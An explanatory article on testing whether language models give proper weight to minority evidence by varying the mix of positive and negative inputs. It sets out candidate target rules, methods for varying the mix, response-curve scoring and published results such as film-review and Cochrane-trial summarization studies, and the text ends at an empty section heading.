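# Testing whether language models weigh minority evidence by varying the mix of positive and negative inputs

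## What the test varies and what answer to expect

People use large language models to digest sets of documents that disagree, such as customer reviews of a product, results from several trials of the same drug, or arguments for and against buying a stock. The model has to combine the documents into one answer, perhaps a forecast or a short summary. A common worry is that the side with fewer documents has too little influence on that answer. Researchers check for this with a *mix test*, in which they keep the task fixed, change how many of the documents are positive and how many are negative, and record how the answer changes.

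Suppose a model reads ten reviews of a kettle, seven positive and three negative, and judges whether the kettle is good. Each review is an *evidence item*, meaning one input that supports or opposes a conclusion (here, that the kettle is good). The *mix* is the ratio of positive to negative items in the prompt, written as counts (here, 7:3). The seven positive reviews are the *majority side* and the three negative ones are the *minority side*. These terms refer only to the number of items on each side, not to social groups. If a tester replaces four of the positive reviews with negative ones, the mix becomes 3:7 and the negative reviews become the majority side.

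The *readout* is the form in which the tester takes the answer. It can be a label such as "positive", a probability, a star rating, or the sentiment that a separate scoring program measures in a written summary. The choice of readout can determine the test's result. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of coin tosses. They read the answer both as the probability the model assigned to heads as the next outcome and as the number of heads it said to expect in the next hundred tosses. A perfect reasoner would give the same figure both times. With records of 64 tosses, the next-outcome probability in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, followed the share of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean full tracking. The stated estimates of the three smallest models had slopes of only 0.02 to 0.32, so a tester who read only those would have concluded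 that the tosses hardly mattered.

The last thing to specify is the *target rule*, which states what output a given mix should produce. A requirement such as "the model should take the three negative reviews into account" is too vague to serve as one. If the model answers "positive" to a mix of seven positive and three negative reviews, the answer alone doesn't show whether it ignored the three. Under some reasonable rules, "positive" is the correct output for a 7:3 mix, while under others it discards most of what the reviews contain. The target rule is also needed to identify *majority dominance*, the fault that many mix tests are designed to detect, in which the minority side has less effect on the output than the rule specifies.

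### Four rules for the same ten reviews

The simplest rule is the mean. If each positive review scores 1 and each negative review 0, seven positive reviews out of ten give a target of 0.70. Every review counts equally, so changing one from positive to negative always lowers the target by 0.10. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule in experiments with film reviews and clinical trials. For films, the target is readily available because Rotten Tomatoes publishes a "Tomatometer" score, the fraction of reviews that are positive. The paper's general form of the rule is a weighted mean, (1/n) Σ αⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is what item j reports and αⱼ is how much that item counts. The weights matter for trials because a standard way of pooling them weights each one by the inverse of its variance, so a large, precise trial counts for more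 than a small, noisy one.

Majority vote returns whichever label has more items, so the answer is "positive" at 6:4, 7:3 and 10:0. The three negative reviews at 7:3 don't affect the answer, which is appropriate because the output can only be a single label. The answer would change only if enough of the seven positive reviews were negative instead: switching two would produce a tie, and switching three would make the verdict negative. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority vote is the optimal way to pick the right option when all the voters are equally accurate. However, the winning label doesn't show how close the vote was.

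A third rule treats the ten reviews as a sample and tries to estimate the rate behind them, the share of all buyers who like the kettle. It starts from a *uniform prior*, which means that before reading anything it counts every possible share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k positive reviews out of n, the probability that the next buyer will like the kettle is then

(k + 1) / (n + 2),

which for 7:3 is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.67. In effect the rule adds one imaginary positive review and one imaginary negative review to the pile. Their influence fades as real reviews come in, and at 70:30 the answer is already 0.696.

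A single positive review with no negative ones also gives 0.67, since (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3, but this estimate rests on much less evidence than the one from ten reviews. Adding one negative review to each lowers the single-review estimate to 0.50 and the ten-review estimate only to 0.62. Li and colleagues make the same point with coins. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both predict 0.5, but the next toss changes the first estimate more.

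The fourth rule is Bayesian updating on a yes-or-no fact. Here the kettle either is good or is not (say it either has a design fault that makes it leak, or it doesn't), and each review is a fallible report about which. Assume that every review is right 70% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, and that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. A positive review is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to appear if the kettle is good as if it is bad. So each positive review multiplies the odds that the kettle is good by 2.33, and each negative one divides them by the same number. Three negatives cancel three positives and four positives remain. Starting from even odds, the result is

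(0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1,

a probability of 0.97.

The three negative reviews affect the odds much more than that figure suggests. Without them, the odds would be about 377 to 1, a probability of 0.997. Including them divides the odds by almost 13 but lowers the probability by only 0.03, because near 1 even a large change in the odds changes the probability very little. Under the mean, the same three reviews lower the result by 0.30. A tester who plots probabilities against the mix could therefore see a nearly flat line from a model that is weighing every item correctly.

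The usual solution is to work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. On that scale, each positive review adds 0.85 and each negative one subtracts 0.85, so equal and opposite items cancel whatever the current total. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) show a model experimental results from biology one at a time, ask for a probability after each, and take the change in log-odds as the weight the model gave to the latest result.

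| Mix | Mean | Majority vote | Rate from a uniform prior | Yes-or-no fact, items 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:0 | 1.00 | positive | 0.89 | 0.997 |
| 7:3 | 0.70 | positive | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 5:5 | 0.50 | tie | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3:7 | 0.30 | negative | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 52:48 | 0.52 | positive | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 70:30 | 0.70 | positive | 0.70 | almost exactly 1 |

The 52:48 row surprises people because the last rule gives it 0.97, the same as 7:3, while the mean drops from 0.70 to 0.52. Opposite items cancel under the last rule, so its answer depends only on the difference between the two counts, which is four in both mixes. The result goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who studied juries. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) compares a jury of twelve that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of a thousand that splits 507 to 493. If all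 the jurors are equally competent and vote independently, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is fourteen votes and the first jury's is twelve.

It is partly reasonable to doubt that the answer at 52:48 should be as high as 0.97. If reviewers were independent and right 70% of the time, a hundred of them would usually split near 70:30 one way or the other, and almost never as evenly as 52:48. Anyone who saw such an even split would have good reason to doubt the 70% figure or the independence of the reviews. So a model that answers well below 0.97 may have made an arithmetic mistake, or it may have noticed that the stated assumptions fit the reviews badly.

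The Bayesian rule also needs two numbers that the mix does not supply. List's general formula has both of them. With a margin of m, a reliability of p and a prior probability r that the conclusion is true,

P = r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ).

If the mix stays at 7:3 but the reliability drops from 70% to 60%, the answer falls from 0.97 to 0.84. If the reliability stays at 70% but only one kettle in ten is good, the answer is 0.77. An ordinary prompt with ten reviews includes neither the reliability nor the share of good kettles, so 0.97 is the right answer only for a reader who shares the assumptions behind it.

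Some testers avoid this problem by putting the assumptions into the prompt. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tell the model the prior, the reliability of each report (65%) and the process that generated the reports, so that every mix has one exact answer for a given prior. For six independent reports that split 4:2, the correct probability is 0.53 with a prior of 0.25, 0.78 with a prior of 0.50 and 0.91 with a prior of 0.75. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact weights. Two smaller models were less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three agreeing independent reports the weight of nearly four, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too near the stated prior. The better current models can evidently come close to the Bayesian answer when the prompt states all the assumptions, but this doesn't show whether they weigh evidence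 in a similar way when they read a page of kettle reviews.

### When the minority side should win

So far every review has been as good as every other. Now let the seven positive reviews come from people who boiled the kettle once and are right 60% of the time, and the three negative ones from people who tested it for a year and are right 90% of the time. Each positive review multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each negative one divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds that the kettle is good are

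1.5⁷ / 9³ = 17.1 / 729 ≈ 0.023,

which makes the probability about 0.02. The minority side should win, and by a wide margin.

The general rule behind this is the *log-odds weighted vote*. Give each item a weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is its reliability, add up the weights on each side, and go with the heavier side. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided that the items are independent, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the reliabilities are known. In the kettle case a 60% review weighs 0.41 and a 90% review weighs 2.20, so the totals are 2.84 for the kettle and 6.59 against it. One long-term tester is worth a little over five casual buyers. It would take seventeen casual buyers to outvote the three testers,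 and sixteen would still lose.

When all the reliabilities are equal, the weights are equal too, and the rule reduces to a majority vote. An item that is right half the time gets zero weight. Below one half the weight is negative, so a positive review from someone who is usually wrong about kettles counts as evidence against the kettle. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for combining the answers of several language models. In its toy example, three of five models favour answer B but the right answer is A. A majority vote picks B, while weighting the models by reliability gives A.

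The log-odds rule requires knowing how reliable each source is. Rozza and colleagues estimate reliabilities from patterns of agreement over many questions, which is possible when the same few models answer all of them. Ten strangers who reviewed one kettle have no such history. Berend and Kontorovich note that when the reliabilities are unknown, no single rule is best across all the values they might take. For sources with a short track record, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated reliability minus one half. If the estimates were 60% for casual buyers and 90% for testers, each buyer's review would weigh 0.1 and each tester's 0.4. The three testers would still outweigh the seven buyers, by 1.2 to 0.7, but thirteen buyers would be enough to outvote them, whereas under the log-odds rule it would take seventeen. With thirteen to sixteen buyers, the two rules give opposite verdicts,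 and both are defensible.

A test that scores a model only by the number of items on each side can therefore mislead when the items plainly differ in quality. With an expected answer of 0.70, such a test would penalize a model for agreeing with the three testers and would accept an answer of 0.70, which is a serious mistake.

Source reliability also affects whether siding with the majority is an error. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. One against one, the models generally favored a government agency over a social media account. When two different accounts made the same claim in separate tables, all 13 switched to the accounts' version. If the agency is right 90% of the time and each account 70%, the agency's odds of being right are 9 to 1, compared with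 combined odds of 5.4 to 1 for the accounts, so the switch is an error. If each account is right 80% of the time, their combined odds rise to 16 to 1 and the switch is correct. The experiment gave the models no reliability figures, so the switch alone doesn't show whether they erred. The stronger evidence of a failure is that the models also switched when one account's claim appeared twice, because repeating a claim adds no independent evidence.

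Stating the reliabilities in the prompt would remove the ambiguity, but the model might still not use them. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models had to choose between written summaries, numerical data and the output of outside tools that pointed to incompatible conclusions. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit statements of which source was reliable.

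A reviewer may also be more reliable in one direction than the other. The examples above assume that reviewers are as good at spotting a good kettle as a bad one, which is doubtful for product reviews because many people are generous. Suppose that 90% of buyers praise a good kettle and 40% praise a bad one. Praise then multiplies the odds that the kettle is good by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while a complaint divides them by 6. A 7:3 mix now gives odds of about 1.35 to 1, a probability of 0.57. At 52:48 the probability is practically zero, because a good kettle would almost never get 48 complaints in 100 reviews. With the margin fixed at four, more reviews therefore make it less likely that the kettle is good. List proves that whenever competence differs between the two directions, the answer depends on the total number of votes as well as the margin.

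### "How many liked it?" and "Is it good?"

Which rule applies depends on what the prompt asks. "How many liked it?" is a question about the reviews, and it can be answered by reading and counting them. Reporting that seven out of ten were pleased doesn't require knowing how reliable the reviewers are or how common good kettles are. The mean is the right rule if the readout is a share, and majority vote is right if it is a label. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) includes a prompt of this sort, with instructions to classify each text as positive or negative, count the texts under each label, and return the label with more, or −1 for a tie. Given seven positive reviews and three negative ones, a model that returned "negative" because the complaints were better argued would be getting the task wrong.

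"Is it good?" is a question about the kettle, so the reviews now serve as evidence, which can be weak, misleading or redundant. The same 7:3 mix can justify a probability of 0.97 if all the reviewers are 70% reliable, or 0.02 if the complaints come from knowledgeable reviewers. The uniform-prior rule fits an intermediate question, "Will the next buyer like it?", which goes beyond these ten people but still concerns what buyers say.

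The answer to expect depends largely on whether the reviewers disagree about a fact or about taste. If they disagree about whether a design fault makes the kettle leak, either the seven positive reviewers or the three negative ones are wrong, and it makes sense to ask which group is more likely to be mistaken. Whether a drug works is the same kind of question. If the three simply dislike the colour, nobody is mistaken. There is no underlying fact to infer, so an answer of 0.97 would be absurd when the reviews show only that most people like the kettle and some don't. Film reviews are mostly about taste, which is probably why the mean suits them.

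For real questions of the second kind, the reliability of each piece of evidence is rarely known. In the benchmark that Igoe and colleagues built, the model has to judge whether a hypothesis is true, for instance that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. It sees up to sixteen results from other experiments, some closely related and some hardly relevant, and a held-out experiment supplies the correct answer. Counting the results for and against would be a poor rule, since the closest experiment may deserve more weight than several distant ones. No one can calculate the exact probability for a single case, so the researchers check the model's updates against outcomes over many cases. If a model shifts its odds by a certain factor, the odds that the hypothesis turns out to be true should shift by that factor too. This check can't show whether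 the model weighed any particular mix correctly. Over many cases, the models tended to update more than the outcomes justified.

Many everyday prompts don't make clear which of the two questions they mean. "Read these reviews and give me a verdict" could be a request for a tally or for a judgement, and two models that interpreted it differently could both answer well. To compare answers across mixes, testers therefore have to choose one question and keep its wording fixed. Even a rewording that leaves the correct answer unchanged can affect the results. Li and colleagues told models a coin's rate of heads, showed them new tosses, and then asked either for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. Under one wording, no amount of new evidence moved the answer away from the stated rate, while under the other, the stated rate carried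 as much weight as 54 tosses.

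## Measuring how far an answer moves with the mix

After choosing a question and its wording, the tester has to change the mix, and every way of doing so also changes something else.

### Deleting, replacing and resampling

The easiest way to vary the mix is to delete items. Suppose a kettle has twenty reviews, twelve positive and eight negative. Deleting six of the positive reviews lowers the positive share from 0.60 to 0.43, but it also cuts the total to fourteen and makes the prompt about 30% shorter. If the answer changes, you can't tell from this comparison alone whether the share, the total or the length caused it.

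Adding eight negative reviews instead gives 12:16, which has the same share of positive reviews as 6:8 but twice as many reviews. Running both prompts helps separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of reviews. A model that reports the mean should give the same answer to both. A model that treats each review as a 70% reliable report about a yes-or-no fact should give different answers, because negative reviews lead by two in 6:8 and by four in 12:16. Its probability that the kettle is good should be 0.16 for 6:8 and 0.03 for 12:16.

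| Change to a 12:8 mix | New mix | Total | Share positive | Lead of the positive side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12:8 | 20 | 0.60 | +4 |
| Delete six positives | 6:8 | 14 | 0.43 | −2 |
| Add eight negatives | 12:16 | 28 | 0.43 | −4 |
| Replace six positives with negatives | 6:14 | 20 | 0.30 | −8 |

Deleting positive reviews one at a time also lowers their share by unequal amounts. Removing the first of the twelve lowers it by 0.02, while removing the last lowers it by 0.11. A plot of the answer against the number of deleted reviews will therefore curve even if the model follows the mean exactly.

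Replacing a positive review with a negative one keeps the total fixed but changes the positive reviews' lead by two. The tester can't tell whether losing the supporting review or adding the opposing one mattered more. The tester also has to find or write the new negative reviews. Complaints about a different kettle may mention parts that this one lacks. A language model can rewrite praise as criticism, but the rewritten review may be more forceful or less detailed than the original.

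*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) gave models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies statistically, and asked for a conclusion. Other language models scored that conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. When Ha and colleagues negated the factual claims in every abstract, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 3.16 to 1.01, and the other six systems ended up at about the same level. The researchers regard this as a failure to reject false evidence. As a mix test, it shows only that conclusions reverse when all the evidence does. Negating everything turns a 7:3 mix of positive and negative abstracts into 3:7, so a model would reverse its answer whether it counted every abstract or ignored the minority side.

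Resampling avoids both shrinking totals and rewritten text. The tester keeps the twenty reviews as a pool and draws ten at a time, such as seven positive and three negative for one prompt and five of each for another. With twelve positive and eight negative reviews, the pool can supply any mix from 2:8 to 10:0. The drawback is that two draws differ in content as well as in mix. For example, only some 7:3 draws include the one complaint about an electric shock. There are 44,352 possible 7:3 draws, so the tester can take many draws at each mix and average the answers.

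### Taking the minority side away

The most direct way to test whether the three negative reviews affect the answer at 7:3 is to run the prompt with all ten reviews, run it again with only the seven positive ones, and compare the answers. The difference combines the effect of the content of the three negative reviews with the effect of having ten reviews instead of seven. A third prompt separates these effects by replacing the negative reviews with three neutral ones of similar length, which might give the kettle's capacity and the delivery date without judging the kettle.

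Suppose the model's probability that the kettle is good is 0.95 with seven positive reviews, 0.85 with three complaints added, and 0.86 with three neutral reviews added instead. The complaints lower the probability by 0.10, but neutral reviews lower it by 0.09, so the content of the complaints accounts for only 0.01 of the drop. A tester who compared only the first two figures would attribute the whole drop to that content.

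How much the answer with three complaints should differ from the answer with three neutral reviews depends on the target rule. Under Bayes' rule, neutral reviews carry no evidence about a yes-or-no fact, so the answer with them should equal the answer at 7:0. If reviews are 70% reliable, the three complaints should lower the log-odds by 2.54, or 0.85 each. Under the mean, the tester first has to decide how to count neutral reviews. If each scores 0.5, the target with neutral reviews is 0.85. If they are left out, the target stays at 1.00.

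A review intended as neutral may also carry an opinion. A buyer who writes only about the delivery date may have found nothing to praise, and a model could reasonably treat that as faint criticism. Testers can check by giving the model only the three neutral reviews and comparing its answer with the one it gives without any reviews.

Models are unreliable at reporting which items influenced their answers, though asking them takes less work than varying the mix. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with about nine web documents each. For 200 of them, Naphade removed one document at a time and noted which removal changed the probability of "yes" the most. Llama-3.1-70B, a mid-sized open model, named that document for only 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

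Removing one item at a time can understate the influence of items that overlap. If all three complaints describe the same leak, removing one leaves two that still describe it, so the answer may hardly change, even if removing all three would change the verdict. At least one prompt therefore has to leave out every minority item.

### The response curve and its scores

Comparing 7:3 with 7:0 measures the minority side's influence at only one mix. To see how the influence varies, the tester runs many mixes and plots the output against the share of positive items, which gives the *response curve*. The curve is a straight diagonal line for a model that follows the mean and a step at 0.5 for a majority voter. For a yes-or-no fact with a fixed number of items, it is a steep S shape.

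Researchers usually condense the curve into a few scores. The *slope* is how much the output changes per unit of share along the best-fitting straight line. When both run from 0 to 1, an output equal to the mean has a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 means going from all negative to all positive reviews moves the output across half of the scale.

The *midpoint* is the share of positive reviews at which the output crosses the neutral value, here 0.5. A model that always answers 0.2 below the true share has the correct slope, so the slope alone wouldn't reveal its bias, but its midpoint is 0.7 instead of 0.5.

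*Correlation* measures how closely the points follow a straight line, however steep the line is. A model that answers 0.45 when every review is negative and 0.55 when every review is positive, with an even rise in between, has a correlation of 1 but a slope of only 0.1. *R-squared* is the fraction of the variation in the outputs that the fitted line accounts for. With a single straight line, it equals the square of the correlation, so it doesn't reflect the slope either. Some researchers calculate R-squared against the target itself rather than the best-fitting line, which would give the same model a score of 0.19 instead of 1.

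When the model answers with a label, the natural score is the *flip rate*, the share of trials in which the model changes its choice after the mix changes. Experiments on stock decisions use it, for example. The flip rate captures a shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 but misses a larger one from 0.95 to 0.55.

Naphade combines the flip rate with a second measure, the flip threshold, which is the average number of opposing documents needed to change an answer. The experiment starts from a model's answer without documents and adds opposing documents until the answer changes, up to a maximum of ten. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions, the lowest rate of the four models. When it did change, it needed an average of only 1.27 documents, also the lowest. Llama therefore looks like the hardest model to move by flip rate but the easiest by flip threshold. This is possible because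 the threshold excludes questions on which the answer never changed.

Averaging over questions can hide movement too. Llama's average probability of "yes" barely changed, from 0.681 without documents to 0.688 with the full set, but its yes-or-no answer changed on 12.1% of the questions. Shifts towards "yes" on some questions probably cancelled shifts towards "no" on others, although Naphade measured the answer and the probability separately, and the two may not agree.

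### A majority voter with good scores

A pure majority voter can get respectable scores on a test of proportional weighing. Let the share of positive items, x, take values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let the output y be 1 when x is above one half and 0 when it is below. Both have an average of 1/2. Their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is

∫ x dx (from 1/2 to 1) − (1/2)(1/2) = 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8.

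The variance of x is 1/12 and that of y is 1/4. The fitted slope is the covariance divided by the variance of x:

slope = (1/8) / (1/12) = 1.5.

R-squared is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

R² = (1/8)² / (1/12 × 1/4) = 0.75.

The correlation is the square root of that, about 0.87. This voter gives the same answer at 51:49 as at 99:1, but many readers would take such a correlation as good evidence that the model weighs both sides.

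The slope of 1.5 might identify the voter, but only if its outputs reach 0 and 1, and written summaries rarely get such extreme sentiment scores. Suppose the voter's summaries score 0.83 whenever most reviews are positive and 0.17 whenever most are negative. The slope is then about 1.0 and the midpoint is 0.5, as the mean requires, and R-squared is still 0.75. The slope also depends on which mixes the tester chose. Using only shares between 0.3 and 0.7 raises the original voter's slope to 3.75.

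Comparing two mixes with the same majority, such as 6:4 and 9:1, helps distinguish a model that averages its inputs from one that follows the majority. Between these mixes, the mean rises by 0.30, while a majority voter's answer stays the same. Readers can make this comparison if the tester publishes the whole curve, but not from the summary scores alone.

### Deleting film reviews in steps of ten per cent

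DeYoung and colleagues described the mix test for written summaries in a 2023 preprint, and later versions of the paper added GPT-4 and several other systems. Their film data come from Rotten Tomatoes and cover 9,095 films with about 244,000 reviews, roughly 27 per film. For the human summaries, they used the short consensus that the site's staff had written for each film.

To turn a summary into a number, they trained BERT, a small language model, on film-review excerpts with detailed sentiment ratings. They first tested this classifier on the human summaries, where its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the films' Tomatometer percentages (an R-squared of 0.70). The remaining variation includes both the classifier's mistakes and cases where the staff's wording was kinder or harsher than the percentage, and these figures don't show how much each contributes.

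They then took films with mixed reviews and deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10%, up to 100%, while keeping all the negative ones. They repeated this with the negative reviews. After each deletion, a model wrote a new summary and the classifier scored it. Across the human summaries, sentiment rose with the share of positive reviews at a slope of 1. The models' slopes were generally flatter. Their summaries also tended to jump between low and high sentiment, and it usually took a large change in the mix to move the tone much.

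A model that follows the majority but uses moderate wording could produce a flat slope with jumps. So could a model that leans towards one tone for each film and switches only when the inputs strongly favour the other. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The classifier probably didn't flatten the models' curves simply by avoiding extreme scores, because it gave the human summaries a slope of 1.

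The human slope of 1 comes from a different task. The staff wrote one consensus per film, from the full set of reviews, so their slope reflects differences between films, such as a widely panned one and a widely loved one. The models had to respond to deletions from a single film's reviews, which may be harder. Human writers might also have produced flatter slopes on that task.

Deleting reviews to change the mix also shortens the input. A film with twelve positive and eight negative reviews starts with twenty, but has only twelve at the all-positive end of the curve and eight at the all-negative end. The most extreme mixes always have the fewest reviews, so the curve partly reflects how a model handles short inputs.

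The table gives R-squared for some of the systems. Pegasus, LED, PRIMERA and the T5 models are relatively small summarizers that DeYoung and colleagues trained for the task. The last column shows results for a remedy they also tried.

| Summaries by | Original reviews | After deletions | Original reviews, best of five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 0.697 | – | – |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 | 0.749 |
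| LED | 0.551 | 0.524 | 0.656 |
| Pegasus | 0.530 | 0.499 | 0.694 |
| T5-Base | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.721 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 | 0.814 |

On the original reviews, GPT-4 scored well above the human staff. After the deletions, it fell below all the smaller summarizers in the table, whose scores dropped by only 0.03 to 0.06. The best score after the deletions, 0.634, came from QT, an older system that copies sentences from the reviews instead of writing its own.

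DeYoung and colleagues offer two guesses about the reason for the drops. The first is that the models had memorized the original summaries during training. That would fit GPT-4 well. If it recognized a film and recalled its critical reception, it could match the Tomatometer without weighing the reviews, and deleting half of them would not change its answer. Much of its 0.808 score would then come from memory. The second guess is that the deletions removed the most strongly worded reviews and left the models with less evidence. This explains less of the gap, since the smaller systems read sets with similar deletions and their scores fell little.

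The readout may also have favoured GPT-4 on the original reviews, because its summaries were longer than those of the other systems and gave the classifier more text to score. These R-squared values are squared correlations, so they don't directly measure undersensitivity, which means that the tone moves too little. The slopes and the jumps provide the evidence for that. The fall from 0.808 to 0.457 means that GPT-4's tone followed the share of positive reviews much less consistently.

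### How much shuffling changes the answer

A summary can also change when the mix stays the same but the documents are reordered. Neither a critics' consensus nor a pooled trial result should depend on that order. DeYoung and colleagues tested this *order invariance* by shuffling each set of inputs one hundred times and generating a summary for each order. To save money, they used ten shuffles for GPT-4 on one hundred sets.

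For films, they subtracted each film's average sentiment from the scores of its shuffled versions. A model that ignored order would have produced only zeros, but the differences were spread fairly widely. For medical reviews, they recorded how often the summary reported a significant treatment effect across the shuffled orders. That fraction should be 0 or 1 for each set of trials, and values in between mean some orders reversed the conclusion. GPT-4 and QT varied less than most of the other systems, and QT is insensitive to order by design. Later experiments examine which positions in the prompt carry the most weight.

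Shuffling also provides a baseline for the mix test. Deleting the third review moves every later review up one place, so some of the resulting change may come from the new positions. If shuffling ten reviews typically moves the sentiment by 0.08, a shift of 0.05 after one deletion is weak evidence that the deleted review mattered. Testers can address this by averaging over several orders at every mix. Low sensitivity to order is not a merit by itself, because a system that always wrote the same summary would pass the shuffling test but fail the mix test.

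### Reversing the result of a set of trials

The medical half of the study uses about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international non-profit that assesses evidence on treatments. The reviews cover some 16,500 trials. Each review includes a written summary and usually a meta-analysis that shows what the summary should report.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reproduces a Cochrane meta-analysis of two trials of a cholera vaccine. Vaccinated people had 0.24 times the risk of people given a placebo in one trial and 0.55 times the risk in the other. The trials carry 50.8% and 49.2% of the weight, respectively, and the pooled risk ratio is 0.36. Because Cochrane publishes every trial's result and weight, a tester can drop a trial and recalculate the target. Dropping either trial here would still leave a statistically significant benefit,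 so this review can't be used for a test that needs the conclusion to reverse.

DeYoung and colleagues found 139 usable reviews with conflicting evidence. They ranked the trials in each review by weighted effect size, then removed subsets to make a significant pooled result non-significant, or the reverse. They measured the outcome with RobotReviewer, an existing program that predicts whether a text reports a significant effect.

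The models' scores on these altered sets were mostly close to their earlier ones, but their conclusions became much less consistent. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that the models detected some of the added uncertainty but not the change in the finding. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.530. PlanSum, an older system for summarizing opinions, had the highest accuracy, 0.741, but a program that always reported "no effect" would do just as well if about three quarters of the altered sets had no significant effect.

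The readout is the weakest part of this experiment. When DeYoung and colleagues ran RobotReviewer on the human-written summaries, its predictions scored a macro-F1 of 0.577 against the meta-analyses. F1 combines how often a program is right when it reports a category with what share of the real cases in that category it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the two categories, "significant" and "not significant". A perfect program scores 1, and coin flipping would score just under 0.5 on these data. RobotReviewer's predictions matched the meta-analyses 68.6% of the time, but about a third of the reviews report a significant effect, so always answering "not significant" would be right about as often.

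Because the readout is this noisy, an individual summary that seems to miss a reversal may have reported it correctly. The noise also casts doubt on GPT-4's score of 0.628 on the original trials, which is higher than the human score. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may score higher because it tends to open with a direct statement about whether the treatment works, which a program can classify more easily than a careful human paragraph.

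Significance is also an awkward target when the tester deletes trials, because it depends on the amount of data as well as on what the data show. Suppose four trials of equal size each slightly favour a drug, with a test statistic of 1.2 (the usual threshold for significance is 1.96). Pooling all four gives 2.4, which is significant. Pooling any two gives 1.7, which is not, although both trials still favour the drug and the estimated effect is the same. A summary of those two trials could fairly stay mildly positive, but the test would count it as wrong if the classifier labelled it as reporting a significant effect. The subsets in the study were mostly less extreme, since they came from conflicting trials, but the same problem affects them to some degree.

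### Choosing among several summaries

DeYoung and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the model. The model writes five candidate summaries, using a search method that penalizes candidates for resembling one another. A separate classifier estimates what share of the input reviews is positive, and the system outputs the candidate whose sentiment is closest to that share. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 0.37. The candidates scored between 0.24 and 0.43, and the closest scored 0.41.

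For PRIMERA, R-squared on the original reviews rose from 0.608 to 0.749. Choosing among five ordinary candidates, without the penalty for similarity, reached only 0.685. GPT-4 barely improved, from 0.808 to 0.814. Selecting by the true Tomatometer score instead of the estimate raised PRIMERA to 0.890 and GPT-4 to 0.914. The models could evidently write summaries with the right tone, but those often weren't the ones selected.

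Part of the improvement is circular, because the sentiment classifier that picked the summaries also graded them. If it scores a candidate wrongly and the wrong score happens to match the target, the system selects that candidate and the measured result improves. In a blind comparison, which is better evidence, two members of the team judged 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries and preferred the selected ones significantly more often. However, the pairs came from the 20% of films where the two versions differed most in measured sentiment, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. The gains in the table were also measured on the original reviews, so they don't show that selection would make a summary's sentiment change more when reviews are deleted.

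For medical reviews, the system can decline to answer if none of the five candidates agrees with the expected conclusion. PRIMERA's macro-F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.617, with no answer in 28% of cases, and GPT-4's rose from 0.628 to 0.653, with no answer in 45%. Abstaining makes sense when a misleading summary could affect someone's treatment. But the expected conclusion is a majority vote over the trials, each counted as significant or not. Three small trials can therefore outvote two large ones, which a meta-analysis would often not allow. A system that follows this rule can make its output favor the majority too heavily even when the underlying model weighed the trials well.

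### Whether the result holds for newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full design, with stepwise deletions from real sets of reviews, on models from 2025 or 2026 and published the results. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used similar material in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and several open models on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and had another language model rate each summary from 1 to 10. One rating was for whether the summary reflected how common each opinion was. When the prompt asked the models to merge all the reviews themselves, GPT-5 scored 6.83 and the small Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.31. But they left each film's mix of positive and negative reviews unchanged, so their ratings can't produce a response curve, and a model could score well by remembering a film's reception.

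Naphade varied the documents given to four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B. With the full sets, the models agreed with the majority of documents on 68% to 73% of questions. The experiments add documents against a model's initial answer or to a balanced pair. They don't vary the share of documents on each side through a range of values, so they measure how often answers flip but not how much answers change with the share.

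GPT-4's results from the film test are a poor guide to current models, because the best of these did so well in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. A useful repeat of the test would need films that the models can't have read about, either invented or released after their training ended. It would also need to keep the number of reviews fixed and have people write new summaries for some of the altered sets.

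## When a model follows the larger side

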